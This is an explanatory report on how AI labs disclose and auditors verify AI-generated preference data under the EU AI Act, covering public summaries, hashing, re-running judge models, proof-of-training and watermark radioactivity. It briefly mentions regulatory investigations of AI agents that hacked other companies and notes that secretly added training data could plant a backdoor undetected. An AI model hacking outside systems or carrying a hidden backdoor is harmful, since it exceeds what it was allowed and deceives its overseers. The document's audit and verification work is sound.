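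Apertus is a family of open models from Switzerland. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives much more detail about public data than the other two. It names 18 large datasets, describes each one and gives its licence. But in section 2.5 the institute ticked "Yes" and entered nothing else. It also put "N/A" under model dependencies, although the model card, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, describes the models as further-trained versions of Apertus 1.0.

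The Apertus Charter provides more information about the values the developers aimed for than any of the three summaries. The model card advertises "open values" and refers readers to the charter for the principles behind the model's responses. The EU summary links to code for preparing the post-training data, though in July only the code for the previous version was available.

### The Trinity College Dublin assessment

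*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading these summaries, which cover general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The method, developed at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, uses 242 metrics. Each metric tests one piece of information for one quality, such as whether a provider's contact details are complete. Sections 2.5 and 2.6 together account for 28 of the metrics.

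An assessor scores each metric 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by a weight for the metric's importance. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count toward a transparency grade, while accessibility and comprehension count toward a separate usefulness grade. The assessors also include the template's optional fields in the assessment, to reward providers who disclose more than the minimum.

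By January 2026 the researchers had found only five documents to grade, none of them from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The original Apertus summary did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's data summary for Phi-4, which the company had not labelled as an EU summary, got a D and an F. Hugging Face lost marks on section 2.5 for listing marketed models in the field meant for other models. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same researchers argued that if small teams could complete the template, well-funded labs could too.

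The number of public summaries rose sharply around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave the counts as of 7 August. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one. Some of the increase reflects new models and continued searching, but the prospect of fines probably helped. Summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra are still missing. The lab found one for GPT-5.6 Luna, but OpenAI's entry for GPT-6 Astra doesn't specify which GPT-5.6 model it used.

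In the December list, GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 has a C and a D+, and Apertus 1.5 has a B+ and an A+. These grades cover the whole summary, so they are a poor guide to section 2.5. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the part on synthetic and other data 51 per cent for transparency and 41 per cent for usefulness, and notes that Anthropic had not listed its generator models.

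The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave Apertus 1.5 a transparency score of 100 per cent on the same part, although the entry was blank after "Yes". Under the assessors' own method, a "Yes" makes the remaining fields necessary, but they seem to have treated those fields as not applicable. As a result, a blank entry scored about twice as well as a vague one. That August evaluation gave Apertus 1.5 only a C and a C+ overall, because the institute had said it used web crawlers without giving any details. The December grades are much higher.

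One researcher scored each of the first five summaries and another checked the scores with that researcher, so the absence of recorded disagreements doesn't show that independent assessors would agree. Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested the method with the summaries' intended users. Because they derived the metrics from the template, a provider could get full marks without revealing anything about the judge's instructions.

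### Enforcement since August 2026

During the first year, the AI Office relied on informal discussions with providers, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the summary or had not answered earlier informal questions.

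A company that ignores such a request can receive a second one, and then a fine for failing to reply. These requests are inquiries and do not establish that anyone broke the law. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October on the better-known investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which concern AI agents that hacked other companies, not training summaries.

Providers may have to defend their summaries for years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A lab that has kept its generation record could still show in 2031 which models it used to generate training data in 2026.

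The AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the template correctly and can request changes. It can easily spot a blank field or one that gives a kind of model instead of a name. A missing judge model is much harder to detect, because a list of three generators looks complete whether or not there was a fourth. To find the omission, the AI Office would need the provider's confidential documentation or a tip from an employee. Mätzler notes that the Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

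### Trade secrets, rightsholders and values

The Act requires the European Commission to take account of trade secrets, so providers completing the template must give more detail about public sources than about private ones. The Commission says it sought to protect commercially sensitive information, including how providers "curate the data and train their models". That description covers constitutions, judge prompts and filters.

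Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argues that properly completed summaries would reveal no meaningful trade secrets, because all the major developers pre-train on roughly the same public data. This is a good argument for disclosing web sources, but a weaker one for preference data, where developers' methods differ more. Still, naming a marketed judge model reveals much less than disclosing its prompt, and OpenAI has already named three of its generators.

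The template's focus on rightsholders also explains some of what is missing. The Act describes the summary as a way to help people with legitimate interests, "including copyright holders", enforce their rights under EU law. A list of scraped websites is more useful for this purpose than a constitution, because a novelist whose book is in the training data may have a legal claim, while someone who objects to a model's values usually doesn't.

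The Commission's list of interests is broader, however, and includes researchers who want to evaluate a model's risks and companies that need to guard against discrimination in products built on it. Both groups could find the principles that a judge applied at least as useful as the names of websites. For example, a company that uses a model to advise tenants would want to know whether the judge had favoured cautious or confident legal answers.

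Adding the constitution to the template could be legally difficult, because Article 53(1)(d) covers "content used for training" and the trained model may never see the constitution. The Commission could make a more modest change that fits the existing wording by requiring providers to state whether they used AI feedback and to list judge models separately from generator models. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend more structured questions, better guidance and a central website for all summaries, but they don't propose this change.

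Providers can already use the optional comments in section 2.5, without waiting for a new template. OpenAI entered "N/A" there for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 has no comments in that section. Both companies already publish the principles they want their models to follow. Linking to the version in force during training would let readers match a particular model to a particular text without revealing any secrets.

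## Checking that a record is true

When a provider links to its constitution, readers have to trust that its judge model used that text. Checking this takes evidence that providers rarely publish, such as model weights, raw files and training logs. Regulators can legally demand some of this evidence, but other auditors need the provider's agreement.

### What the AI Office can ask for

Besides the public summary, the AI Act requires providers to write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists what it must contain, including the training methods, what the model is designed to optimise for, where the data came from and how the provider selected it. Only providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must also describe "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Providers of open models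 without systemic risk don't have to write the documentation.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form that providers can use for this. The code is voluntary, but Annex XI applies whether or not a provider signs it. These fields could cover AI-generated preference data:

| Field in the form | What it could reveal | Suggested length |
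|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | That the provider made or commissioned synthetic data that isn't public | Tick box |
| How data was obtained and selected | Models and methods that generated synthetic data; methods and resources for annotating data | 300 words |
| Data curation methodologies | Filters | 300 words |
| Design specifications of the training process | The use of preference data and what the training optimises for | 400 words |
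| Decision rationale | Why the provider chose a particular judge or constitution | 200 words |
| Number of data points | The size of the data, to two significant figures | One number |

The field on how data was obtained is the most useful, because it covers both generators and judges. A judge model is a resource for annotating data, so a provider that names only its generators has given an incomplete answer. But the field's 300 words have to cover all the training, testing and validation data. The lab in the running example has room to name its checkpoint, constitution version and judge template, but a large developer couldn't do the same for dozens of pipelines. Companies that build products on the model see the tick box and the description of the filters, but not this field.

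There is no field for the constitution, the judge's prompts or the discarded pairs, but the AI Office can ask for more. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may request "any additional information" it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, and can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. It could clearly request a judge's name if section 2.5 of the public summary omitted it. A request for 100,000 preference pairs to find out which values they train into a model would be harder to justify. The Commission also states in its notice on the summary that the AI Office will not check whether a provider used specific content for training.

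If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, under the powers described on the European Commission's *Article 92* page. Access can include model weights, source code, the hosting infrastructure and everything the provider's own employees can reach, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which also turned the draft five-year limit on fines into law. But these powers concern the model under evaluation, and an unreleased judge is a different model. A provider could argue that the Commission can't have access to the judge unless it can show that it needs it.

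The August 2026 requests covered cybersecurity and safety as well as copyright, according to Euractiv. Mätzler reports that the Office expected providers to have drafted their documentation already. An auditor who wants to test preference data in the meantime can use four kinds of check, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least effort.

### Checking the record against itself

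An auditor can do the first check with only the record. In the running example, the auditor can apply the lab's filter to all 100,000 rows and see whether exactly 82,000 pass. The auditor can also recount the tokens, look up the 40,000 public prompts in version 1.1 of their dataset, and confirm that no pair is older than the checkpoint that judged it.

Random choices leave a pattern that an auditor can test. The software gave each of the 12 principles an equal chance, so each should have governed about 8,333 pairs, with a standard deviation of

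$$\sqrt{100{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{12} \times \tfrac{11}{12}} \approx 87$$

The recorded counts for principles 7 and 11, 8,412 and 8,290, are both within one standard deviation of the expected 8,333. A count of 9,000 would be more than seven standard deviations away, and would mean that the software wasn't drawing principles evenly. It would also be suspicious if all twelve counts fell within five of 8,333, because people who invent data tend to make it too regular.

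This kind of check works well for finding mistakes, and Argilla found some in UltraFeedback by comparing its critiques with its scores. It works poorly against fraud, because anyone who can write a pipeline can also write a program that invents consistent rows.

### Comparing files with earlier hashes

The second check is whether anyone has changed the files since the lab made them. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 64 characters long for the common SHA-256. Changing one letter produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. The lab lists its files and their hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest with a private key, and has an outside service add a time stamp. Under EU law, the date on a "qualified" time stamp is presumed accurate.

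When the lab stamps its files matters more than which hash function it uses. It should stamp the constitution, the templates and the judge's weights before it generates anything, so that it can't swap in a more attractive constitution later. It should stamp all 100,000 rows before filtering, which makes it much harder to deny that the 18,000 discarded pairs existed. It should then stamp the remaining 82,000 pairs before training.

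The lab doesn't have to reveal the whole dataset to prove that one pair belongs to it. It can hash each row, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat until a single hash, the root, remains:

$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_{\text{left}} \,\|\, h_{\text{right}})$$

This structure is a Merkle tree. With 100,000 rows, it has 17 levels, so the lab can prove that pair 041377 was in the stamped dataset by showing that row and 17 hashes. Each row should include some random characters. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short text and confirm the guess by hashing it.

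The code of practice requires much less than this. Its signatories agree to protect their documentation from "unintended alterations", and the form has a field for a hash of the released model, if one is available. Neither measure covers the training data. The regulation on evaluations requires an electronic signature on documents sent to the Commission, but the signature identifies the sender and doesn't show when the lab made the data.

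A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since it was timestamped, but the file could already have been false by then. A lab could also timestamp two versions of its constitution and later produce whichever looked better. An outside body can prevent this by numbering each lab's manifests in sequence and keeping the list, so that a missing one is obvious.

### Asking the judge again

To check that the named judge produced the recorded verdicts, an auditor has to run the judge again. In the running example, the auditor picks 400 of the 82,000 kept pairs at random and loads the checkpoint of 9 March. The auditor then runs each pair in both orders with the stored prompts, averages the probabilities and notes which answer scores higher. This costs about $4 at one cent a pair, and getting the checkpoint running takes additional work.

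Suppose the judge prefers the recorded winner in 320 pairs, or 80 per cent. The margin of error, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} \approx 0.039$$

or about 4 percentage points. If the auditor re-judged every pair, agreement would probably fall between 76 and 84 per cent.

Whether 80 per cent is a bad result depends on the judge. Many judges sample their verdicts, so they can give a different one the second time, and even an accurate record wouldn't score 100. If a vote matches the majority with probability $q$, two votes match each other with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. The consistency that Banerjee and colleagues measured implies that two votes would match about 85 per cent of the time on helpfulness prompts and 79 per cent on summaries. The true figures would be somewhat higher because some pairs are easier than others. A result of 80 per cent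 would therefore be unremarkable for a lab that stored one such vote per pair.

The judge in the running example should do better because it ran at temperature 0, always choosing the most likely token, and the lab dropped every pair whose verdict changed when the order was reversed. Some of the remaining pairs are still close calls that passed the filter by luck.

The auditor therefore needs a baseline for how often two runs of the archived judge agree. The auditor can get one by running the judge twice on another 400 pairs and comparing the results. This doesn't depend on the lab's honesty, but it misses any effect of differences between the lab's equipment and the auditor's. The lab can measure that effect by re-judging a sample when it makes the data and including the result in the stamped record. If the baseline is 95 per cent, agreement with the recorded verdicts is 15 points lower,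 with a margin of about 4.5 points on the difference, so chance is a very poor explanation.

The shortfall doesn't show how many verdicts are wrong. Let $b$ be the baseline, $f$ the share of verdicts that came from somewhere else, and $a$ the rate at which that other source agrees with the archived judge. The expected agreement is

$$(1-f)\,b + f\,a$$

With a baseline of 0.95, a result of 0.80 could mean either that a third of the verdicts were coin flips ($a=0.5$) or that three-quarters came from a similar but undisclosed judge ($a=0.75$).

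The shortfall doesn't prove dishonesty either. The lab might have archived the wrong checkpoint, or a software update might have changed the template. The disagreements are the best guide to the cause. If they all date from one night, a failed server is more likely than an undisclosed judge. The stored probabilities also help. A reversal of pair 041377, where the judge was almost certain, would be alarming, while a change from 0.51 to 0.49 would mean little.

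A random sample can also miss a problem confined to one principle. Suppose the lab never re-judged the pairs under principle 11 after rewording that principle, contrary to its record, and half of those verdicts would change under the new wording. Only about 24 of the 400 sampled pairs fall under principle 11, so the result would drop by about 3 points, which is within the margin of error. Sampling 200 pairs from each principle would expose the problem and cost about $24.

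A good result doesn't rule out altered verdicts. If an employee had reversed 500 verdicts on one topic, the sample would contain two or three of them, which would be hard to tell apart from the 20 or so disagreements that the baseline predicts.

Checking the generator's output requires a different test, because one changed word early in an answer alters everything after it. The auditor can feed the stored answer to the generator, rather than generate a new one, and check each token in turn. The record gives the temperature and random seed, so the auditor can work out which token the software should have drawn at each step. Nearly all of the 212 tokens in answer 1 should match, with exceptions only where two tokens were nearly tied, while text from a different model would quickly fail the test.

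### What defeats re-running

The lab in the running example can archive its own checkpoint, but a commercial provider hosted the model that wrote its 90,000 example answers. Once the provider retires that model, nobody outside the company can re-run it to check the record. If the provider announces the retirement date in advance, the lab can run a sample on both the old model and its replacement and record how often they agree. Later auditors could use that rate as a rough baseline when they re-run the work on the replacement.

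A lab that relies on a hosted judge can check for silent version changes by sending it the same 50 test pairs every hour during generation. A sudden, lasting change in the answers would suggest that the provider had changed something, and its timing would show which training pairs the judge labeled before and after the change.

Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. The effect is tiny, but it can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. A judge model that writes a rationale before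 its verdict may then follow a different line of argument. A lab can reduce this variation by recording the hardware, software and group size, or by using slower software that always adds in the same order.

The most serious problem is data that the lab discarded without disclosing it, because re-judging the surviving pairs can't reveal the omission. If the lab had really made 150,000 pairs and deleted 50,000 in which the better answer criticised the lab's products, every remaining pair would still pass.

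An auditor can check for undisclosed filtering by running the whole pipeline again from template P-3 and comparing the new pairs with the recorded ones. According to the record, 79 per cent of pairs with model-written prompts survived the filter, so about 790 of 1,000 new pairs should survive, give or take 25. The topics should also match. If 6 per cent of the new winning answers criticise the lab's products, compared with 0.5 per cent in the record, something other than the stated filter removed such answers from the recorded data. The auditor can also check computing bills and server logs for signs of unrecorded pairs, since making 150,000 pairs costs 50 per cent more than making 100,000.

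### Proving what the model was trained on

A lab could pass all these tests and still train its model on different data. As Hohensinner and colleagues point out, a model's weights contain no links back to its training data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way for a developer to prove which data it used. The developer gives an auditor the data, the code and checkpoints saved during training, and the auditor tests whether they are consistent with each other.

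The method first ties the order of training to the data. The developer hashes every item $d_1,\dots,d_a$ and combines the results into a random seed,

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\dots\circ H(d_a)\circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

where $\circ$ joins strings together and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a number the developer chooses. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of one item would shuffle everything, so a developer can't easily invent a second dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

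Next, the auditor looks for traces of memory. A model does unusually well on text it has just seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure it as

$$M(d,W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on item } d$$

for a checkpoint with weights $W$. It should jump at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on $d$. In experiments with a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, this revealed faked checkpoints and cases where the developer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the data in a segment. Testing 1 per cent of the data added about 1.3 per cent to the cost of training.

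The memory test can't find data that the developer added in secret, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. To detect such data, the auditor has to retrain the model from one checkpoint to the next and check whether the resulting weights nearly match the recorded ones. This exposed additions of 5 per cent in a single segment, but it requires similar hardware and is practical for only a few segments. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could escape detection, including enough to plant a backdoor.

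None of these experiments used preference pairs, and checking those would require some changes. Preference training starts from an existing model, so the auditor would check the starting weights against a known hash instead of deriving them from the seed. Reversing a pair's verdict leaves its text unchanged, so the memory test would have to use the preference loss, which depends on the verdict. The signal might be weak, since Choi and colleagues found less memorisation near the end of training, when each update changes the model less.

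The method also requires the data to exist before training begins. DPO meets this condition. Each round of self-rewarding training does too, because the developer can make a new seed for each new batch of data. Reinforcement learning does not, because the model writes new answers as it learns. A lab that takes the older approach of training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning could prove which pairs trained the reward model, but not what happened afterwards. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this limitation, along with the need to show an auditor confidential data, weights and code.

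*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that runs beside the training program and adds an entry to a signed chain of hashes at every update. Each entry covers the batch of data and compact fingerprints of the model before and after the update. The software also repeats about 1 per cent of updates, chosen at random, to check that the stated data produces the stated change. An auditor can then ask whether a particular item was used or left out. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training with the software took at most 1.19 times as long and used 1.11 times the memory.

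At that rate of checking, the system caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or replace enough data to poison a model. But preference training is much shorter than the pre-training runs that Liu and Sharma tested. With 128 pairs in each batch, the lab's 82,000 pairs make about 641 updates, and the software would repeat only six or seven. If the lab tampered with 64 updates, random repeats alone would catch it with probability $1-0.99^{64}$, or 47 per cent. Repeating 10 per cent of the updates would raise that to more than 99 per cent, and would take little computation because the run is so short.

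The practical version runs part of the checking software on the developer's own machine in a deliberately scrambled form. Liu and Sharma make the strong assumption that the developer can't forge or alter this part. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, would remove much of the need for trust, but they are slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 8 billion parameters could need 13 minutes per update. That is too slow for pre-training, but 641 updates would take about six days.

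Proof of training cannot show who judged the pairs. To check that, an auditor needs to re-run the judge and confirm that the file of re-judged pairs has the same hash as the file used in training.

### Who should hold the archive

Signatories of the code of practice agree to keep their documentation for ten years after releasing a model. That documentation is only the completed form, so a provider could keep the promise and still delete the judge model and every preference pair. Cost is a weak reason to delete them, since a judge with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, which would cost less than $40 to store for ten years at two cents per gigabyte a month.

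The lab would normally keep the archive, but it also has the most reason to destroy or alter it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes that an outside data trust provide training data, then examine a developer's encrypted checkpoints to verify that the developer used nothing else. The paper acknowledges that developers may be reluctant to reveal weights. A central store of many labs' judges and prompts would also attract thieves. A reasonable compromise is for the lab to keep the files while an outside body keeps the signed manifests, which are tiny and reveal almost nothing. The outside body could then detect whether the lab had replaced any files, though it couldn't stop the lab from destroying them.

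An auditor can then work without taking copies. Choi and colleagues suggest using a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The lab would supply data and weights only on that cluster and share only hashes outside it. The auditor should choose the 400 pairs after receiving the manifest, since a lab that knew the sample in advance could clean up those rows. The auditor must also confirm that the machine has loaded the archived judge, using hashing software that the lab didn't supply. The auditor takes away only the number of agreements and a list of row numbers.

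The EU's rules for evaluations allow a similar arrangement. Experts must keep what they see confidential, and the Commission considers whether they have had contracts with the provider in at least the previous 12 months. The Commission can make a provider turn off logging that would show what the evaluators looked at.

These arrangements don't cover a model owned by a company outside the audit. A lab that wants auditors to be able to test a hosted judge later has to negotiate that before generating the data, for instance through a contract that requires the provider to keep the dated version and run it for an auditor on request.

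## What a watermark in generated data can prove

A lab that didn't negotiate such a contract may still find evidence in the text itself if the provider watermarked it. A watermark is a statistical pattern that software puts into generated text, which readers can't see but a detector with the right key can find. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) traces the word to thirteenth-century Italy, where papermakers marked damp paper to identify their products. A text watermark also identifies a maker, and it has an advantage over the tests of grammar and probability that researchers use on unmarked text, because anyone who knows the method can calculate how often unmarked text would test positive by chance.

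### How a green-list watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described the best-known method in 2023. It acts at the moment when the software picks the next token:

1. The software combines the last few tokens with a secret key and hashes the result. The number of tokens it uses is the window, $k$.
2. The hash seeds a random number generator, which divides the model's whole vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fixed share of the tokens, $\gamma$.
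3. The software adds a constant, $\delta$, to the raw score of every green token. It then turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual.
4. The window moves along by one token, and the software makes new lists.

Setting $\delta$ to 3 multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by $e^3$, or about 20. If the two were equally likely before, the green token's probability rises from 50 to 95 per cent. But if the red token had a probability of 99.9 per cent, the green token's rises only from 0.1 to 2 per cent. The watermark therefore accumulates where several tokens are plausible, and is very weak in a quotation or a list of dates.

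The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the key to work out the green list at each position, counts the green tokens and calculates

$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

where $G$ is the number of green tokens, $T$ is the number of tokens scored and $\gamma$ is the green share of the vocabulary. The top line is the surplus of green tokens over what chance would give, and the bottom line is the standard deviation.

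Suppose a 200-token answer contains 130 green tokens and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Unmarked answers of that length would average 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so $z$ is about 4.2. Roughly one in 90,000 unmarked answers would score that high. That is strong evidence about a single answer, but the 82,000 pairs in the running example contain 164,000 answers. A detector that flagged every answer scoring above 4.2 would flag about two, even if none had a mark.

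An auditor can detect a much smaller proportion of marked text by pooling the dataset. If marked text is 65 per cent green, as in that answer, and makes up only 5 per cent of a million tokens, the pool should contain about 507,500 green tokens. Without marked text, the expected count would be 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500, so $z$ is 15. The auditor would know that the dataset contained marked text, but not which rows it was in.

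Google's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, draws several candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine each candidate's score, and the higher score wins. If two different candidates each have an even chance of scoring 1 or 0, the winner will have a 1 three times out of four, and the detector checks for that surplus of 1s. One version leaves each token's probability unchanged on average. Google deployed SynthID-Text in its Gemini models, and in a live test with almost 20 million responses, users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally.

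### The trace in a trained model

An auditor can also look for a watermark in a model, because training on watermarked text can leave a trace of the mark. Researchers call this radioactivity. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a statistical test can detect the trace in language models.

Llama-2-chat-7B, a model from Meta, generated 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, some with a green-list watermark and some without. The green list contained a quarter of the vocabulary, $\delta$ was 3 and the window was two tokens. Six copies of the older Llama-1-7B were then trained, each on a different mixture, with the share of watermarked text ranging from 0 to 100 per cent. The watermark did little harm to the trained models, whose reported average scores on four benchmarks stayed between 15.5 and 15.9 per cent.

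The researchers then tested for the trace with four levels of access. In this table, $p$ is the chance of getting a result at least as strong from a model that had never trained on the marked text.

| What the tester has | Marked share of training text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect model's token probabilities and the marked training text | 1% | $p$ below $10^{-30}$ |
| Only the model's written replies, and the marked training text | 1% | $p$ below $10^{-10}$ |
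| The model's token probabilities, but not the training text | 5% | $p$ below $10^{-5}$ |
| Only the model's written replies | About 10% | $p$ below $10^{-5}$ |

The 5 per cent result corresponds to about 700,000 marked tokens. In that test, the researchers used new text from the same marked model instead of the training text.

Running the detector on the suspect model's output works badly. The green list after one pair of tokens is unrelated to the list after another, so the trace exists only after sequences that were in the model's marked training text. Sander and colleagues therefore fed marked text into the suspect model and checked at each position whether the token it predicted next was green. When they could see only the model's written replies, they prompted it with marked instructions and scored only the tokens that followed sequences common in marked text. This took around 10,000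 queries.

Repeated text can also cause false alarms. The tester has to count each combination of window and token only once, because a phrase that appears 50 times gives the same result 50 times. The tester must also ignore windows that appeared in the prompt, because a model that repeats a phrase from a marked prompt repeats its green tokens too. When Sander and colleagues left out the second rule, a model that had never trained on marked text got an average $p$ below $10^{-30}$ in the test that used written replies. With the rule, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected from a clean model. An auditor should check how the tester handled repetition before trusting a very small $p$.

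A trace can point to a teacher instead of the model that wrote the text. The lab in the running example trained its checkpoint on 90,000 answers from a hosted commercial model. If those answers were marked, the checkpoint's own text could carry a faint version of the mark. In one experiment, Sander and colleagues trained a model entirely on marked text and found the mark in 30,000 tokens of its replies, with $p$ around $10^{-10}$. With a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list, this means that about 26.6 per cent of the tokens were green. Their detection results suggest that text written directly by a marked model would be about 46 per cent green.

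A pool that is 26.6 per cent green could therefore consist entirely of text from a student model, or of ordinary text with about 8 per cent written by the marked model itself. Scoring long answers individually would help distinguish these cases, since any written by the marked model would score highly.

The strength of the evidence depends on the size of the window. When the researchers repeated that experiment with a window of one token, $p$ fell to about $10^{-44}$. With four tokens, it was about 0.04, which is much weaker evidence. SynthID-Text's published settings use the four preceding tokens, so the 5 per cent result may not apply to it. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) also found that models can learn a watermark from marked text, but need far more examples if the mark barely distorts the probabilities.

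Members of Sander's team extended the method to pre-training in 2025. They used a watermarked model to reword benchmark questions, put the reworded questions into the training data of models with 1 billion parameters, and detected the contamination. This supports the original finding but isn't an independent replication. Later training on other data can weaken the trace a watermark leaves, as it can with traces of unmarked text.

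A positive result doesn't show that a developer deliberately trained on another company's output. Sander and colleagues note that paid annotators sometimes use chatbots to do their work. As providers watermark more of their output, some of it will also reach the web and pre-training data. A tester should compare the suspect model with others trained on web text from the same period, because they may all carry a faint trace of the watermark.

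### Why preference pairs are a harder case

A bare verdict is too short to carry a useful mark. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, a single green token gives a $z$ of 1, and an unmarked verdict would score the same half the time. Pooling the verdicts doesn't help, because the judge's letter always follows the same closing words of the template. Once the tester removes repeats, 100,000 verdicts leave only two combinations, the template followed by A and the template followed by B.

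A green-list mark could also distort the verdicts. If A were green after that template and B were red, a $\delta$ of 3 would multiply A's odds by about 20 every time. At temperature 0, the judge would choose B only if B had been more than 20 times as likely as A before the mark was applied. The lab's filter would catch most of the distorted verdicts, because the judge would tend to choose A in both orders. If a lab uses a hosted judge and sees a strong preference for one letter, a watermark is a possible cause.

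If the judge also writes a rationale, that text may be long enough to carry a watermark. The watermark could then help identify the judge's provider, which is another reason to store rationales word for word.

The answers are usually long enough too, but DPO pushes the winner and the loser in opposite directions. Using the earlier figures of 46 per cent green for marked text and 25 per cent for unmarked text, marked text has a surplus of 21 green tokens per 100. For two answers of equal length, the early effect on the model should be roughly as follows:

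| Winner | Loser | Winner's surplus minus loser's, per 100 tokens | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | Marked | 0 | Little or none overall |
| Marked | Unmarked | 21 | Towards green tokens |
| Unmarked | Marked | −21 | Away from green tokens |

In the last case, the suspect model's score could fall below zero, and a test for high scores would miss it. Preference pairs like those for Olmo 3, with preferred responses from a large model and rejected responses from a much smaller one, would fit the second row if only the large model's text were watermarked.

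The effects may not cancel completely even when both answers have the same mark. In pair 041377, the winner has 212 tokens and the loser 148. If a marked model had written both, the winner would have a surplus of about 44.5 green tokens and the loser about 31, leaving a net surplus of about 13. The two answers also contain mostly different word sequences, and the trace is specific to each sequence. Training might therefore leave a positive trace on the winners' sequences and a negative one on the losers'. These would cancel only if the tester added them together, and an auditor who has the pairs could avoid that by scoring the two groups separately.

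These are predictions from the DPO formula. Sander and colleagues trained their models to imitate marked answers, and none of the three radioactivity studies measured what happens when training favours one marked answer over another. The trace might be fainter in any case, because preference training usually changes a model more gently. Sander and colleagues found that multiplying the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, by ten strengthened their result from about $10^{-32}$ to $10^{-58}$. Zephyr's DPO training used a rate one twentieth of the lowest in that experiment.

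Training through a reward model also makes the mark harder to detect, because the language model then learns from its own new answers. The mark in the original pairs can reach it only if the reward model has learned to favour green tokens, which it is unlikely to do when winners and losers have the same mark. In the running example, a tester would have a better chance of finding the commercial model's mark, because the checkpoint was trained to imitate that model's answers before it wrote any pairs.

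### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Providers don't have to mark output generated before 2 August, so older preference datasets may have no marks. Fines can be as high as those for a missing training summary.

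The Commission distinguishes the duty in Article 50(2) from the rules on training content in Article 53. Article 50(2) is meant to help people recognise artificial content when they come across it, and any help it gives in tracing training data is a side effect.

A code of practice published on 10 June 2026 explains how providers can comply. It is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as adequate. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July.

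The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, though it acknowledges that detection may be less reliable than for very long text. It exempts "very short text", which Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) interprets as text under 200 tokens. On that reading, if a commercial system covered by the code had written pair 041377, its provider would have had to watermark the 212-token answer but not the 148-token one. Longer answers would therefore be watermarked more often than shorter ones, and because judges tend to favour longer answers, winning answers would be watermarked more often than losing ones.

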